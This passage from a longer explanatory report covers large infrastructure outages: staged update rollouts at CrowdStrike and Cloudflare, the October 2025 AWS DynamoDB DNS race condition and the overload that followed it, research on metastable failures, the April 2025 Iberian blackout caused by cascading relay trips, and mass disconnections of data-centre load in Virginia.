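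A rough calculation shows how strong this argument has to be. Suppose a file like CrowdStrike's comes along once a year, so staging saves nearly every machine from one stoppage a year. If a break-in is ten times as bad as a stoppage, the two policies are equally good when the one-hour waits let attackers into about one machine in ten each year. That seems far too many for such short delays. If the faulty file comes only once in ten years, the break-even figure falls to one in a hundred, and if a break-in is also a hundred times as bad as a stoppage, rather than ten, it falls to one in a thousand. The answer is then much less obvious, and for a single urgent update against an attack already under way, sending it to every machine at once could easily be better.

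This favours setting the wait by how urgent the change is, with a short wait as the norm. Cloudflare reached a similar view, saying in its December plan that near-instant deployment is useful in many situations but "rarely necessary".

CrowdStrike still sends 10 to 12 files a day, according to IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024), but each now goes to a small test group and then to successively larger ones, with a pause after each step to collect data. Customers can also choose whether to receive the files early or later, as The Record's *CrowdStrike tells Congress of two process changes to address July outage incident* (2024) explains, so a hospital and a software company can weigh the risks differently. This approach depends on enough customers choosing to go early, because if everyone waited, the early group would be too small to reveal much.

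Meyers continued to defend running the sensor in the kernel, arguing that it needs the visibility. Microsoft has pressed for changes across the industry. It met security companies in September 2024 to discuss safer ways of releasing updates, and CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors* reports that members of Microsoft's programme for antivirus makers now commit to testing how they would respond to an incident.

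Cloudflare announced in 2026 that it had finished its own repairs. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* describes a system called Snapstone, which releases configuration changes step by step, monitors the servers and automatically reverses a change if the servers perform worse. Some services now run as separate copies for different groups of customers, and changes reach non-paying customers first.

The servers also have a better fallback for unreadable files. A server that receives one is supposed to keep using the previous file. If it has no previous file, it lets traffic through without a bot score, which admits some bots but keeps websites available. Engineers have emergency access to 18 important internal services through routes that don't rely on the usual login systems, and more than 200 people practised using these routes on 7 April.

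Cloudflare says the November file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. That is plausible, since the file caused errors almost immediately, but it is the company's own assessment, and Cloudflare says only that "most" configuration changes go out gradually. During this work, Cloudflare had two narrower incidents. In January 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Post Mortem*, an automated error in routing settings made a router in Miami announce network paths that it should have kept private. In February, some customers who bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare lost their routes to the internet.

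## The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025, in which automated managers disabled one another

Amazon's outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began when copies of one program did their routine work in an unlucky order, whereas the CrowdStrike and Cloudflare outages began when each company sent out a bad file. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, rents computers, storage and databases to other businesses. Its data centres in Northern Virginia had trouble for fourteen and a half hours. Gergely's *What caused the large AWS outage?* lists Slack, Zoom, Snapchat, Ring cameras, internet-connected mattresses and the British tax authority's website among the services affected. Heise's *AWS Outage* (2025) adds that the messaging app Signal was down for hours.

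AWS published a detailed account three days later, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). First a database lost its address, then the system that manages AWS's servers stalled, and finally health checks took healthy machines out of service. Craig Howard, an engineer on the database team, explained the first stage more fully in a conference talk. Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* is an automatic transcript of the talk. All times below are Pacific.

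### How the database lost its address

To contact an internet service, a computer first looks up the service's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), a distributed directory that turns names into numerical addresses. The service in this case was DynamoDB, a database that many companies and many of AWS's own systems use. In each region it sits behind hundreds of load balancers, which spread incoming requests over many servers. Its DNS records must change whenever AWS adds capacity or a load balancer fails, and software makes nearly all of these changes.

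A program called the DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a plan, a text file that sets out how much traffic each should receive. A second program, the DNS Enactor, carries out the plan by updating the records in Route 53, AWS's DNS service. Three copies of the Enactor run in separate groups of data centres, so that updates continue if one group fails. They take turns by means of a lock, a record showing which copy may currently change a given address. A copy that finds the lock taken waits and tries again.

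An enactor checks that its plan is newer than the one in force only once, before it starts working through a long list of addresses. On 19 October one enactor failed to get the lock several times in a row, and each wait put it further behind. Howard called this very unusual and did not explain why the same enactor kept failing. The table shows what followed, with invented plan numbers.

| Step | Delayed enactor | Second enactor | Plan in force for the database's address |
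|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 110 is newer than plan 109, which it is | Also applies current plans | 109 |
| 2 | Waits for the lock | Applies newer plans, ending with 145 | 145 |
| 3 | Gets the lock and applies plan 110 without checking again | Starts deleting very old plans | 110 |
| 4 | Continues down its list | Deletes plan 110 | None |

The check was correct at step 1 but out of date by step 3. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. The usual remedy is to repeat the check at the moment of writing, so that nothing else can happen between the check and the write.

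An old plan would have done little harm on its own, because a newer one would soon have replaced it. The damage came when an enactor deleted plan 110 while it was still in use. Enactors deleted plans that were many generations old because each update built a complete new set of records, and engineers had worried about running out of room for them. The clean-up relied on the assumption that such plans were no longer in use.

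The spare enactors made this failure possible. If AWS had run only one, no other could have overtaken it.

### Why the automation could not repair the record

At 11:48 p.m. the database's address record became empty. Computers that looked up the address received a valid reply containing no addresses, so they could not connect. Customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could still use those copies, though changes took longer than usual to copy to and from Virginia.

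The enactors should have fixed the record within moments by applying the next plan. But each update also wrote a rollback record pointing to the previously active plan, so that operators could return to it quickly. There was now no active plan to point to, and the program could not handle that. Route 53 applied each update either completely or not at all, so the problem with the rollback record also blocked the repair.

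Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025) lists five mechanisms in this chain that engineers had added to make the system more reliable: the multiple enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback record. Each is sensible on its own. After the outage, AWS's engineers built a mathematical model of the system and found that later changes to the program had introduced a flaw that the original design did not have. Howard said that an automated test might run a million times without producing the sequence that caused the outage, so a model kept up to date with the program would have had a better chance of finding it than more tests.

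The responsible team received hundreds of alarms and took 15 minutes to find the one that pointed to the cause. The plans had long random identifiers, which are hard to compare at night under pressure. Many of the team's repair tools worked through the enactor, which was broken. Engineers had identified the DNS records as the source by 12:38 a.m. and restored them by 2:25. Some customers waited up to 15 minutes more because DNS systems had temporarily stored the empty answer.

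AWS's support site switched to another region as planned, but a system holding account data then returned invalid answers, which locked customers out. The site's designers had set it to bypass that system if no answer came, but not if the answer was invalid.

### How the server manager fell behind

DynamoDB was reachable again after less than three hours, but most of the outage came after that. AWS's EC2 service rents out virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run on physical servers. A program called DropletWorkflow Manager manages those servers. It holds a lease on each server, which is a temporary record that the program is in charge of it. To keep the lease, the program has to complete a check of the server every few minutes.

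The checks depended on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired while the database was unreachable. Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy throughout the outage, but the manager could not start new ones on a server without a lease. Customers who tried to start machines received errors about insufficient capacity, even though the servers were working.

When the database returned at 2:25 a.m., the manager began to re-establish leases across the region. It had so many to process that the attempts timed out before it could finish them, and it queued them again. AWS calls this state "congestive collapse".

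An example with invented numbers shows how a program can work at full speed without making progress. Suppose 10,000 renewal requests are waiting, each expires after 10 minutes, and the manager completes 500 a minute in order of arrival, without discarding expired ones.

In the first 10 minutes, the manager renews 5,000 leases. The other 5,000 requests expire, and 5,000 replacements join the back of the queue. The manager spends the next 10 minutes processing the expired requests, and by then the replacements have expired too. It therefore renews no leases after the tenth minute, although renewing all 10,000 would have taken only 20 minutes.

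The queue is the problem. If Q requests are waiting and the manager handles μ of them a minute, a new request waits Q/μ minutes. The work is useful only if that wait is shorter than the time limit T, which means

Q < μT

The limit here is 500 × 10 = 5,000 requests. Emptying the queue and then admitting 4,000 requests at a time would solve the problem, because the last request in each group would wait only 8 minutes.

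AWS's engineers had no established procedure for this failure and tried several other steps before doing something similar. At 4:14 a.m. they began limiting incoming work and restarting some of the manager's machines, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 the manager had leases on all its servers, three hours after the database came back.

The backlog then moved to Network Manager, which sends each new virtual machine the settings it needs to communicate with others. Network Manager had to process all the updates that had built up overnight, and by 6:21 its updates were arriving late. Customers could start machines again, but some of those machines could not reach the network. The delays lasted until 10:36.

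### How health checks removed healthy machines

The late network settings disrupted a third system, Network Load Balancer, which distributes traffic among a customer's servers. A separate program repeatedly tests the load balancer's machines and the servers behind it, and removes from DNS any that fail. That morning, this program brought new virtual machines into service before their network settings had arrived, so some tests failed even though the load balancers and the servers behind them were healthy.

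The health check results alternated between failure and success, so the program kept removing machines and putting them back. This work overloaded the health checks and delayed them. The delays triggered automatic failover, a safeguard that stops sending traffic to an availability zone (a group of data centres) when the zone appears to have failed. Applications lost working capacity, and some could not handle their traffic with what remained.

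AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 a.m., engineers turned off automatic failover, which returned all the healthy machines to service and ended the connection errors. They turned it back on at 2:09 p.m., shortly after EC2 recovered.

Meanwhile, the bad test results had affected Lambda, an AWS service that runs small programs on demand. From 7:04 they caused automation to shut down some of the virtual machines Lambda depended on, while EC2 could not reliably supply replacements. Replacing faulty machines is normally a reasonable rule, but it depends on replacements being available.

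### Limiting how much capacity automation may remove

AWS promised to add "velocity control" to Network Load Balancer, which would limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed checks trigger failover. The reasoning is that if 2 machines out of 100 fail a check, they are probably broken, but if 60 fail at once, something they share has probably failed, and that may be the check itself.

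Some shared failures are real. If a power cut stopped a whole zone, a limit would keep traffic going to dead machines. An example suggests that fewer requests would fail than one might expect. Suppose an application has equal capacity in three zones, its traffic uses 60 per cent of the total capacity, and health checks report that two zones have failed. The table gives the share of requests that succeed, ignoring retries.

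| | Both zones really have failed | All three zones are healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Automation removes both zones | At most 56% | At most 56% |
| Automation may remove only one | 50% | 100% |

Without the limit, all the traffic goes to one zone, which receives 180 per cent of its capacity. It can serve at most 56 per cent of the requests, and fewer if the overload makes it fail. With the limit, two zones share the traffic. If both are healthy, each runs at 90 per cent of capacity and every request succeeds. If one is down, half the requests fail, but the healthy zone is not overloaded.

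In this example the limit loses 6 percentage points when the checks are right and gains at least 44 when they are wrong. The result depends on the application's load. If the load were 30 per cent of total capacity, one zone could carry all of it, and removing both failed zones would be the better choice. A limit is most useful in systems that run close to full, because they have little spare capacity to absorb a mistaken removal.

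### Where people had to intervene

AWS had automated each of these systems so that they could recover without help, but several needed it.

| Time on 20 October | Problem | What engineers did |
|---|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | Enactors could not replace the empty record | Restored the database's address |
| 4:14 a.m. | The server manager could not re-establish its leases | Began limiting incoming work and restarting machines |
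| 4:40 a.m. | A part of Lambda that reads message queues had not recovered | Restored it |
| 5:38 a.m. | The DNS flaw could have struck any region | Finished switching off the DNS automation worldwide |
| 6:45 a.m. | Redshift was queuing requests for replacement servers that EC2 could not supply | Stopped the backlog from growing |
| 9:36 a.m. | Failover was removing healthy machines | Switched off automatic failover |

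In four of the six cases, the engineers mainly restricted automation. Redshift, AWS's service for analysing large amounts of data, took longest to recover. Its automation replaces servers whose security credentials have expired, but it could not get new servers, so the affected databases stayed out of use. AWS restored the last of them at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, nearly 14 hours after the main outage ended.

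For about an hour and a half, some Redshift customers in every region also could not run queries, because Redshift looked up their user groups through a system in Virginia. AWS called this a defect. Such a dependency is hard to see in advance because it makes no difference until the distant region fails.

### Self-sustaining overload

The server manager stayed overloaded even after the database had returned. Computer scientists call this kind of self-sustaining overload a metastable failure. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Charapko and colleagues, 2021) gave the first general account of such failures, based on years of operating large systems. They can occur without broken hardware or faulty software, and Bronson and colleagues observed that the root cause is often a feature meant to make a system more efficient or reliable. Brooker (2021), an engineer at AWS, welcomed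 the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew the problem well.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) followed with a study of real outages. A simple case in the paper shows the mechanism. A server that can handle 1,000 requests a second receives 700. Some interference cuts its capacity to 600, so requests begin to fail. The users' software resends them, which doubles the load to 1,400. When the interference ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but that is still less than the load, so requests keep failing and the software keeps resending them.

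Companies often run systems where this can happen because it is cheaper. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. A cache, which stores recent answers, can handle 90 per cent of requests, so together they can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, the database faces ten times the load it can handle. Avoiding that risk entirely would mean buying a database ten times as powerful and leaving most of its capacity unused.

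A researcher at the University of New Hampshire compared these systems to an upright cereal box, which a light knock can topple but which takes more effort to stand up again. He wrote that he would not be surprised if Amazon's outage was a failure of this kind. That explanation fits the second stage well but not the first, because the enactors were stuck on a missing record and reducing traffic would not have freed them.

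Whether a server recovers from a surge in traffic can depend on how many requests it allows to queue. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues from AWS and universities simulated a server that handles 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. A client repeats a request up to five times if it gets no answer within 5 seconds. After a ten-minute surge, the server recovered when its queue was limited to 35 requests, but with a limit of 150 it stayed overloaded for the remaining 30 minutes of the simulation.

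The formula above gives a threshold of 10 × 5 = 50 requests, which lies between the two. A request at the back of a queue of 150 waits 15 seconds, and by then its client has given up and sent another. At the back of a queue of 35, it waits 3.5 seconds and gets its answer in time. The shorter queue turns away more requests during the surge, but it lets the server recover.

Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, simulated a busier server, which could handle 10 requests a second and received 9.5. After a 200-second spike, it was still stuck 600 seconds later. When they cut the load to 8 requests a second, it recovered quickly.

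Ordinary queueing theory explains part of this. Without retries, a queue of 100 requests would shrink by 0.5 requests a second at the normal arrival rate and empty in 200 seconds. At 8 arrivals a second, it would shrink by 2 requests a second and empty in 50 seconds. A 16 per cent cut in arrivals quadruples the speed of recovery because recovery depends on the small amount of spare capacity. Retries can use up that spare capacity, in which case the queue never empties.

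### How common it is, and whether shedding load is the best cure

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 such failures at 11 organisations. These included at least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages in a decade, one of them a disruption of DynamoDB in the same region in September 2015. Outages of 4 to 10 hours were the most common, and the longest lasted over three days. Retries sustained more than half of the failures.

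These figures do not show how common the problem is among all software failures, because companies mostly publish reports on severe ones. The reports were often vague, and the researchers marked some cases as only plausible. Alvaro and colleagues call such failures rare in general but surprisingly common among widely reported outages. Both can be true because an overload that ends when its trigger ends seldom makes the news.

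Engineers recovered by shedding load in over 55 per cent of the cases. This is weaker evidence for load shedding than it seems, because Huang and colleagues treated it as one of the signs of a metastable failure when they chose their cases, so it was bound to appear often. The figure also shows only what engineers tried, not how it compares with other remedies. The simulations and AWS's experience with the server manager are better evidence that load shedding works.

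Turning requests away may still not be the best remedy. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, argue that the deeper cause is often the order in which a system does its work. In their model of a retry storm, a server wastes time on repeats of requests it has already answered. If it handles original requests first and repeats later, the failure disappears without the server turning any requests away.

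In the lease example, a better queue design would make load shedding, or limiting incoming work, unnecessary. If the manager discarded expired requests instead of working through them, it would renew the remaining 5,000 leases in the second ten minutes. But engineers can rarely rewrite a program's queue during an outage, whereas they can usually limit its traffic, so load shedding may still be a good emergency measure.

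Farahbakhsh and colleagues also think that "overload" is too narrow a definition of these failures, which they trace to parts that each restore their own stability in ways that disturb the others. In one incident at a large gaming company, this made the number of active servers repeatedly rise and fall. The third stage of Amazon's outage was somewhat similar, in that health checks kept removing and restoring the same machines, although overload also played a part.

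These failures are still hard to predict, even though their mechanism is known. Isaacs and colleagues note that control-plane services, the software in the control layer, are often central to the resulting outages, but a full test of one system can take hours or longer, and there are far too many combinations of settings to test them all. They use quick mathematical models to find the risky settings and then test only those. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) likewise proposes a simple model for predicting whether a system has a state in which it can get stuck. AWS's plans after the outage include regular tests of how the server manager recovers its leases. AWS also plans to use queue length, the quantity that matters in the formula, to limit new work in the systems that distribute network settings.

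### Switching the automation back on

AWS could turn off the DNS automation worldwide because the database did not need it from minute to minute. Without new plans, the address records stay as they are. AWS could not easily add capacity while the automation was off, but Howard explained that it installs DynamoDB's capacity well before it needs it. He recommended designing systems that can freeze in this way, so that a failed controller leaves the last good settings in place. The server manager's leases, by contrast, made a working server unavailable for new machines after a few missed checks.

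AWS had fixed and checked the enactor program by 22 October. It released the fix to one region on 24 October, and by 28 October the automation was running normally everywhere. As of July 2026, AWS's list of its major incidents showed none after this one.

Howard also questioned whether the planner needed to produce so many plans. Most dealt with added capacity or routine shifts in traffic, which could have waited for hours, and with fewer plans the flaw would never have come to light. AWS could send routine changes through a slow, cautious channel and keep a fast one for emergencies, but Howard did not say whether it should. Engineers would then seldom use the emergency channel, and they might discover during an emergency that it did not work.

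AWS had already begun a larger change, dividing DynamoDB into separate copies, called cells, each with its own address and DNS automation, so that a mistake like the one in October would affect only one cell. AWS cannot finish the move until customers update the software they use to connect.

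## The Iberian blackout of April 2025 and the devices that disconnect power equipment automatically

During Amazon's outage, health checks took working machines out of service and left the others with more traffic. For over a century, power grids have used devices that can do much the same. These devices, called protective relays, each measure the electricity at one point in the grid. If the reading stays beyond a set limit for a set time, the relay opens a switch to disconnect the equipment it protects, regardless of how this affects the rest of the grid.

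On 28 April 2025, relays disconnected one group of Spanish power plants after another, and mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power within about 90 seconds. The blackout left more than 50 million people without electricity and was the first in Europe to result from excessively high voltage. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts, who published a factual report in October 2025 and a final report in March 2026. The panel found no single cause (ENTSO-E, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal*, 2026).

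### Frequency, voltage and reactive power

Mains electricity in Europe alternates at 50 cycles a second, and this frequency is the same everywhere on a connected grid because all the large generators turn in step. If customers use more power than power plants supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls across the continent.

Voltage, like water pressure, differs from place to place. Spain's main lines have a nominal voltage of 400 kilovolts (kV), but the actual voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between generators and the electric and magnetic fields around equipment without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power and a lightly loaded one supplies it, so voltage tends to rise when less power flows. Operators can lower the voltage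 by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, or by having power plants absorb more.

Spanish rules required nuclear, coal, gas and large hydroelectric plants to adjust their absorption to the voltage. Wind and solar plants instead absorbed a fixed proportion of whatever power they were producing. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) notes that almost all other grids with many such plants gave up this practice ten to twenty years ago. (EPRI is a research institute for the electricity industry. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review.)

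A plant at the upper end of the usual Spanish range absorbs about 0.2 megavars (Mvar) of reactive power for every megawatt (MW) it produces. If such plants cut their output by 500 MW, they absorb about 100 Mvar less, even if the voltage is already too high.

### The half hour before the blackout

At 12:03 power and voltage in Spain and Portugal began to oscillate about once every 1.6 seconds. *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica's own account, attributes this to a probable malfunction at one solar plant in the province of Badajoz. Voltage dropped during the oscillation, by up to 30 kV in the worst places, so operators disconnected some shunt reactors to raise it. At 12:19 a slower oscillation began, in which whole regions of the European grid swung against each other.

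The operators followed a procedure they had agreed with France. They cut exports to France by 1,300 MW in total, reduced exports to Portugal, and reconnected spare lines in Spain. The oscillations stopped, but less power was flowing through more lines, which raised the voltage. Many of the plants that reduced their output for the export cuts were solar plants in the south, and as their output fell, they also absorbed less reactive power.

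From 12:22 the operators reconnected reactors, but they had to decide on each one and switch it manually. By 12:32 they had connected about 58 per cent of the reactor capacity. They had also asked a gas plant in Andalusia to start up and help control the voltage, but starting it would have taken an hour and a half.

### From the first disconnections to the collapse

At 12:32:00 the voltage on the main grid was still below 420 kV, within the 435 kV limit set by Spanish rules. Over the next minute, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. Small wind and solar plants lost another 208 MW, and demand on local networks appeared to rise by 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar panels had disconnected themselves. Then a relay near Granada disconnected a transformer that linked several plants to the grid.

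The table follows the panel's findings as reported in Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The figures for power crossing the borders come from Red Eléctrica.

| Time | What disconnected | Power | Seconds since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57.2 | Wind and solar plants near Granada | 355 MW | – |
| 12:33:16.5 | Solar plants at two substations in Badajoz | 727 MW | 19.2 |
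| 12:33:17.4 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces, over 0.7 seconds | 928 MW | 0.9 |
| 12:33:20.5 | Link with Morocco | 314 MW of imports | 3.1 |
| 12:33:21.5 | Ordinary (alternating-current) lines to France | Imports that had peaked at 4,609 MW | 1.1 |
| 12:33:24.0 | Direct-current link to France | 1,000 MW of exports | 2.4 |

The plants near Granada had been absorbing 165 Mvar of reactive power, which stayed on the grid when they disconnected. The lines running north from Andalusia also carried less power and therefore absorbed less reactive power. The voltage at the nearby substation rose from below 418 kV to 424 kV. Each later disconnection raised the voltage in the same two ways and brought other plants closer to their own limits.

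A simplified example shows why the relay settings mattered. Suppose the voltage is 430 kV, each plant that disconnects raises it by 3 kV, and the relays at four other plants act at 432, 435, 438 and 441 kV. If a fifth plant fails for any reason, the voltage rises to 433 kV and the first relay acts. That raises the voltage to 436 kV, which triggers the second relay, and soon all four plants have disconnected. If every relay were set at 440 kV, the first failure would cause no others. It would take four separate failures to pass 440 kV, but then any remaining plants would disconnect together.

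Losing so much generation also left Spain short of power, so more electricity flowed in from France. Net imports reached 3,807 MW at 12:33:19.6. This was more than the connection could handle, and the generators in Spain and Portugal fell out of sync with the rest of Europe. Relays then disconnected the alternating-current lines to France. Operators had set the direct-current link to a constant flow during the oscillations, so it did not respond to the shortage and kept sending 1,000 MW to France until the last moment.

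Spain and Portugal had an automatic defence against power shortages that cuts off customers in stages as the frequency falls. It first cut off the pumps at hydroelectric storage plants, which were using about 2,000 MW. The panel found that the system worked as designed, but it was designed for low frequency, and cutting demand reduces the flow on the lines, which raises the voltage. More power plants disconnected, including nuclear reactors, and the grid collapsed at 12:33:24.

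UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's conclusion, based on simulations, that Spain would have fallen out of step "even with significantly higher inertia values". Inertia is the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency. Solar panels do not provide it, and some commentators blamed the blackout on a lack of it. According to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*, ENTSO-E's president said that the problem was voltage control, not renewables. Modern wind and solar plants can control voltage, but Spain's rules did not require them to.

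### Which plants disconnected too early

Red Eléctrica identified 1,917 MW of generation that disconnected in the first three steps listed in the table. It says at least 1,088 MW of this, or 57 per cent, disconnected inappropriately, including 550 MW in Seville and the 355 MW near Granada. For much of the rest, it had no measurements from the point where the plants connect to the grid.

It argues that the plants in Granada should have stayed on, because the voltage at the connection point was below 418 kV, far from any limit. But the relay was measuring the voltage on the other side of the transformer, where the nominal level is 220 kV. A transformer keeps the voltages on its two sides in a fixed ratio until a mechanical device, the tap changer, changes the ratio. The tap changers had probably moved to compensate for the main grid's low voltage during the oscillations. When that voltage rose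 again, they may not have moved back in time, leaving the voltage on the plants' side too high.

Red Eléctrica and EPRI both consider this the likely mechanism, but they draw opposite conclusions. Red Eléctrica considers adjusting the transformer the owner's job. EPRI notes that the voltage had at times changed by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds, which may be faster than ordinary tap changers can follow. If so, the relay detected a real overvoltage and protected equipment that was at risk, and the fault lay with whoever let the grid's voltage change so quickly.

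The panel's findings support parts of both accounts. It found that some plants disconnected too early because their relays were set below the legal limits or acted instantly when they should have waited for a brief peak to pass. But the panel could not determine for every plant whether it had followed the rules. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025’* (2026) quotes the panel's explanation that the owners of many plants said they had no recordings of the fault.

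Operators could let the voltage reach 435 kV, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so even plants that followed the rules had little margin. Red Eléctrica replies that the plant limits are minimums, and that a relay should normally be set at least 2 per cent higher and include a delay. The panel wants Spain to keep the voltage below 420 kV, as most of Europe does, which would leave a margin even when some relays are badly set.

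### Who was responsible

Red Eléctrica also blames the conventional plants, which it says absorbed less reactive power than they were supposed to. The panel confirmed that several large plants met their targets less than the required 75 per cent of the time, but added that the rules did not specify how quickly plants had to respond and set no financial penalty for falling short.

EPRI's review stresses the operator's decisions. Fewer voltage-controlling plants were scheduled for 28 April than for any earlier day in 2025. One had dropped out the night before, and Red Eléctrica had not replaced it. Operators also carried out more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, which EPRI thinks may have made it harder for them to track the state of the grid. Red Eléctrica denies any wrongdoing.

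In its defence, Red Eléctrica says that engineers design grids to survive the loss of any one component, and sometimes two, and that the grid suffered up to twelve such losses that day. Most of these losses were not independent, which weakens the defence. The early disconnections helped cause the later ones, and the plants followed the same rules and faced the same rising voltage.

All three sources have some connection to the parties. Red Eléctrica is defending itself, the generators paid for EPRI's review, and the panel belongs to an association of grid operators and had a member from Red Eléctrica. But experts from Austria and Hungary led the panel, which also included regulators from many countries, and it left the question of liability to the national authorities. Its account is the most convincing of the three because it explains why the grid was fragile before any relay acted. Perfect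 relay settings might only have delayed the trouble, because margins were narrow, reactors were operated by hand and solar plants could not respond to voltage.

### Restarting a grid from nothing

Most large power stations need electricity to start, for their pumps, fans and control systems. After a total blackout, operators must begin with plants that can start without it, usually hydroelectric ones that need only a battery and water behind a dam. Engineers call this a black start. Operators connect a few customers to the first plant, then use its power to start others. This creates a small island of supply, and operators must balance its generation and demand by hand. They can join two islands when both are running at the same frequency.

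Spain tried black starts in several regions while also taking power from France and Morocco. The attempts failed in Galicia, Cantabria, Andalusia and other areas, which had to wait for electricity from their neighbours. Portugal reconnected to the European grid through Spain at 6:36 p.m. and had fully restored its grid by 12:22 a.m., almost 12 hours after the collapse. Spain finished restoring its grid at about 4 a.m., after about 15 and a half hours.

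Lost telephone connections slowed the restoration of power. The national grid operators' own systems kept running, but voice lines failed at the power plants and local network companies that the operators needed to coordinate with. Researchers have modelled in detail how telephone networks and the restoration of electricity depend on each other. Solar plants also caused trouble because they started producing again when power returned to their lines, and this uncontrolled output upset the balance of the small islands.

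Klaus Kaschnitz, one of the panel's two leaders, nonetheless considered the recovery "quite rapid", according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*. The panel wants grid operators and important power plants to have voice links that work for at least 24 hours without public networks. It also wants realistic black-start tests every three years. Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout* reports that rescuers evacuated between 30,000 and 35,000 passengers from stranded trains. Traffic signals also went dark, as they did that December in San Francisco, where robotaxis had to cope with unlit signals.

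### The data centres that counted to three

Equipment that uses electricity can also disconnect itself. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a device that protects a power line from lightning failed in the eastern United States, and about 1,500 MW of demand dropped off the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the continent's grids, found that all of the lost demand was from data centres. NERC's *Incident Review* does not give the number of data centres or the location, but PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and nearby states, places the event in the territory of Dominion, Virginia's main power company.

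The failure caused a short circuit, and automatic switches cut the line off. Since many faults on power lines are brief, the switches then reconnected the line in case the fault had cleared. They were set to do this three times at each end. The fault was permanent, so each reconnection caused another short circuit. The voltage nearby fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal six times in 82 seconds, for less than a tenth of a second each time.

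Data centres have batteries or flywheels that take over during such voltage dips. Most of this equipment returns the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But many data centres also had a program that counted the dips and, after three within a minute, moved the whole site to backup power until a person switched it back. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of load then disconnected from the grid and stayed off for hours.

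Only the device that started the incident had malfunctioned. The line's switches made their usual attempts, and the counters followed their rule. The problem came from how the two worked together, which apparently nobody had checked. NERC's timings show that no one-minute period contained more than four dips, so a counter set to five would have left the data centres on the grid.

This was a common-cause failure, because the sites experienced the same dips and followed similar rules. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems for data centres at Amazon, explains that the rules were similar because companies copied the same reference designs from one campus to the next. Each owner also had good reason to be cautious, since switching to batteries costs almost nothing and a crashed rack of servers is expensive.

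When demand is lost, less power flows through the lines and the voltage rises, as it did in Spain when generation was lost. In 2024 the voltage rose to 7 per cent above normal, and operators brought it down. On 22 July 2026, a fault on a line in northern Virginia led data centres using 2,970 MW to disconnect. The voltage rose, which led others using 1,099 MW to disconnect as well. The net loss of demand was about 3,800 MW, the largest of its kind that PJM had seen.

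The second wave was 37 per cent as large as the first, so the branching ratio for that step, measured in megawatts, was about 0.37. No third wave followed, and PJM brought supply and demand back within the required limits in nine minutes. The ratio comes from one event and could be quite different with more data centres or a weaker grid.

### Rules for large users of electricity

In January 2025, NERC was still asking whether large users should be subject to its standards. It published recommendations for grid companies later that year and issued a stronger alert in May 2026. In the alert, NERC asks planners to collect the settings of data centres' backup systems, including how and when they reconnect. Under NERC's draft criteria, sites that draw 20 MW or more from a high-voltage connection would have to register if at least 1 MW of that is for computing.

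On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest disconnection, the US energy regulator ordered NERC to submit binding standards by the end of the year. The standards will not yet specify which dips a data centre must stay connected during. PJM expects those requirements in 2027. Texas's own rules for staying connected during dips took effect on 1 August 2026.

The electronics in wind and solar plants also used to disconnect during minor disturbances. PJM agreed voluntary guidelines for these plants in 2019. Savalia notes that mandatory standards followed, and he expects them for data centres too.

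### The case for disconnecting

The main argument for automatic disconnection is that replacing equipment destroyed by a fault takes far longer than restarting a grid. High voltage can break down the insulation in a transformer, and manufacturers build large transformers to order, which often takes more than a year. The published list of things that slowed Spain's restoration includes failed telephones and failed black starts but not equipment damage, which the relays may have helped prevent.

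Disconnection also kept the failure from spreading. When the lines to France and Morocco disconnected, those countries kept their power and could help restart Spain's grid. This is a strong argument for relays at the border between two grids, where each side can run alone. The argument is weaker for relays at individual plants, because a plant that disconnects removes support that the other plants need.

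By a rough calculation, damage to one power plant could prevent the production of much more electricity than customers went without in the blackout. If a plant with an average output of 100 MW stayed connected during an overvoltage, lost its transformer and was out of service for two years, the lost production would be about 1.75 million megawatt-hours (MWh). Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand in the blackout, according to Digital Substation. If supply came back evenly over 16 hours, customers went without about 205,000 MWh.

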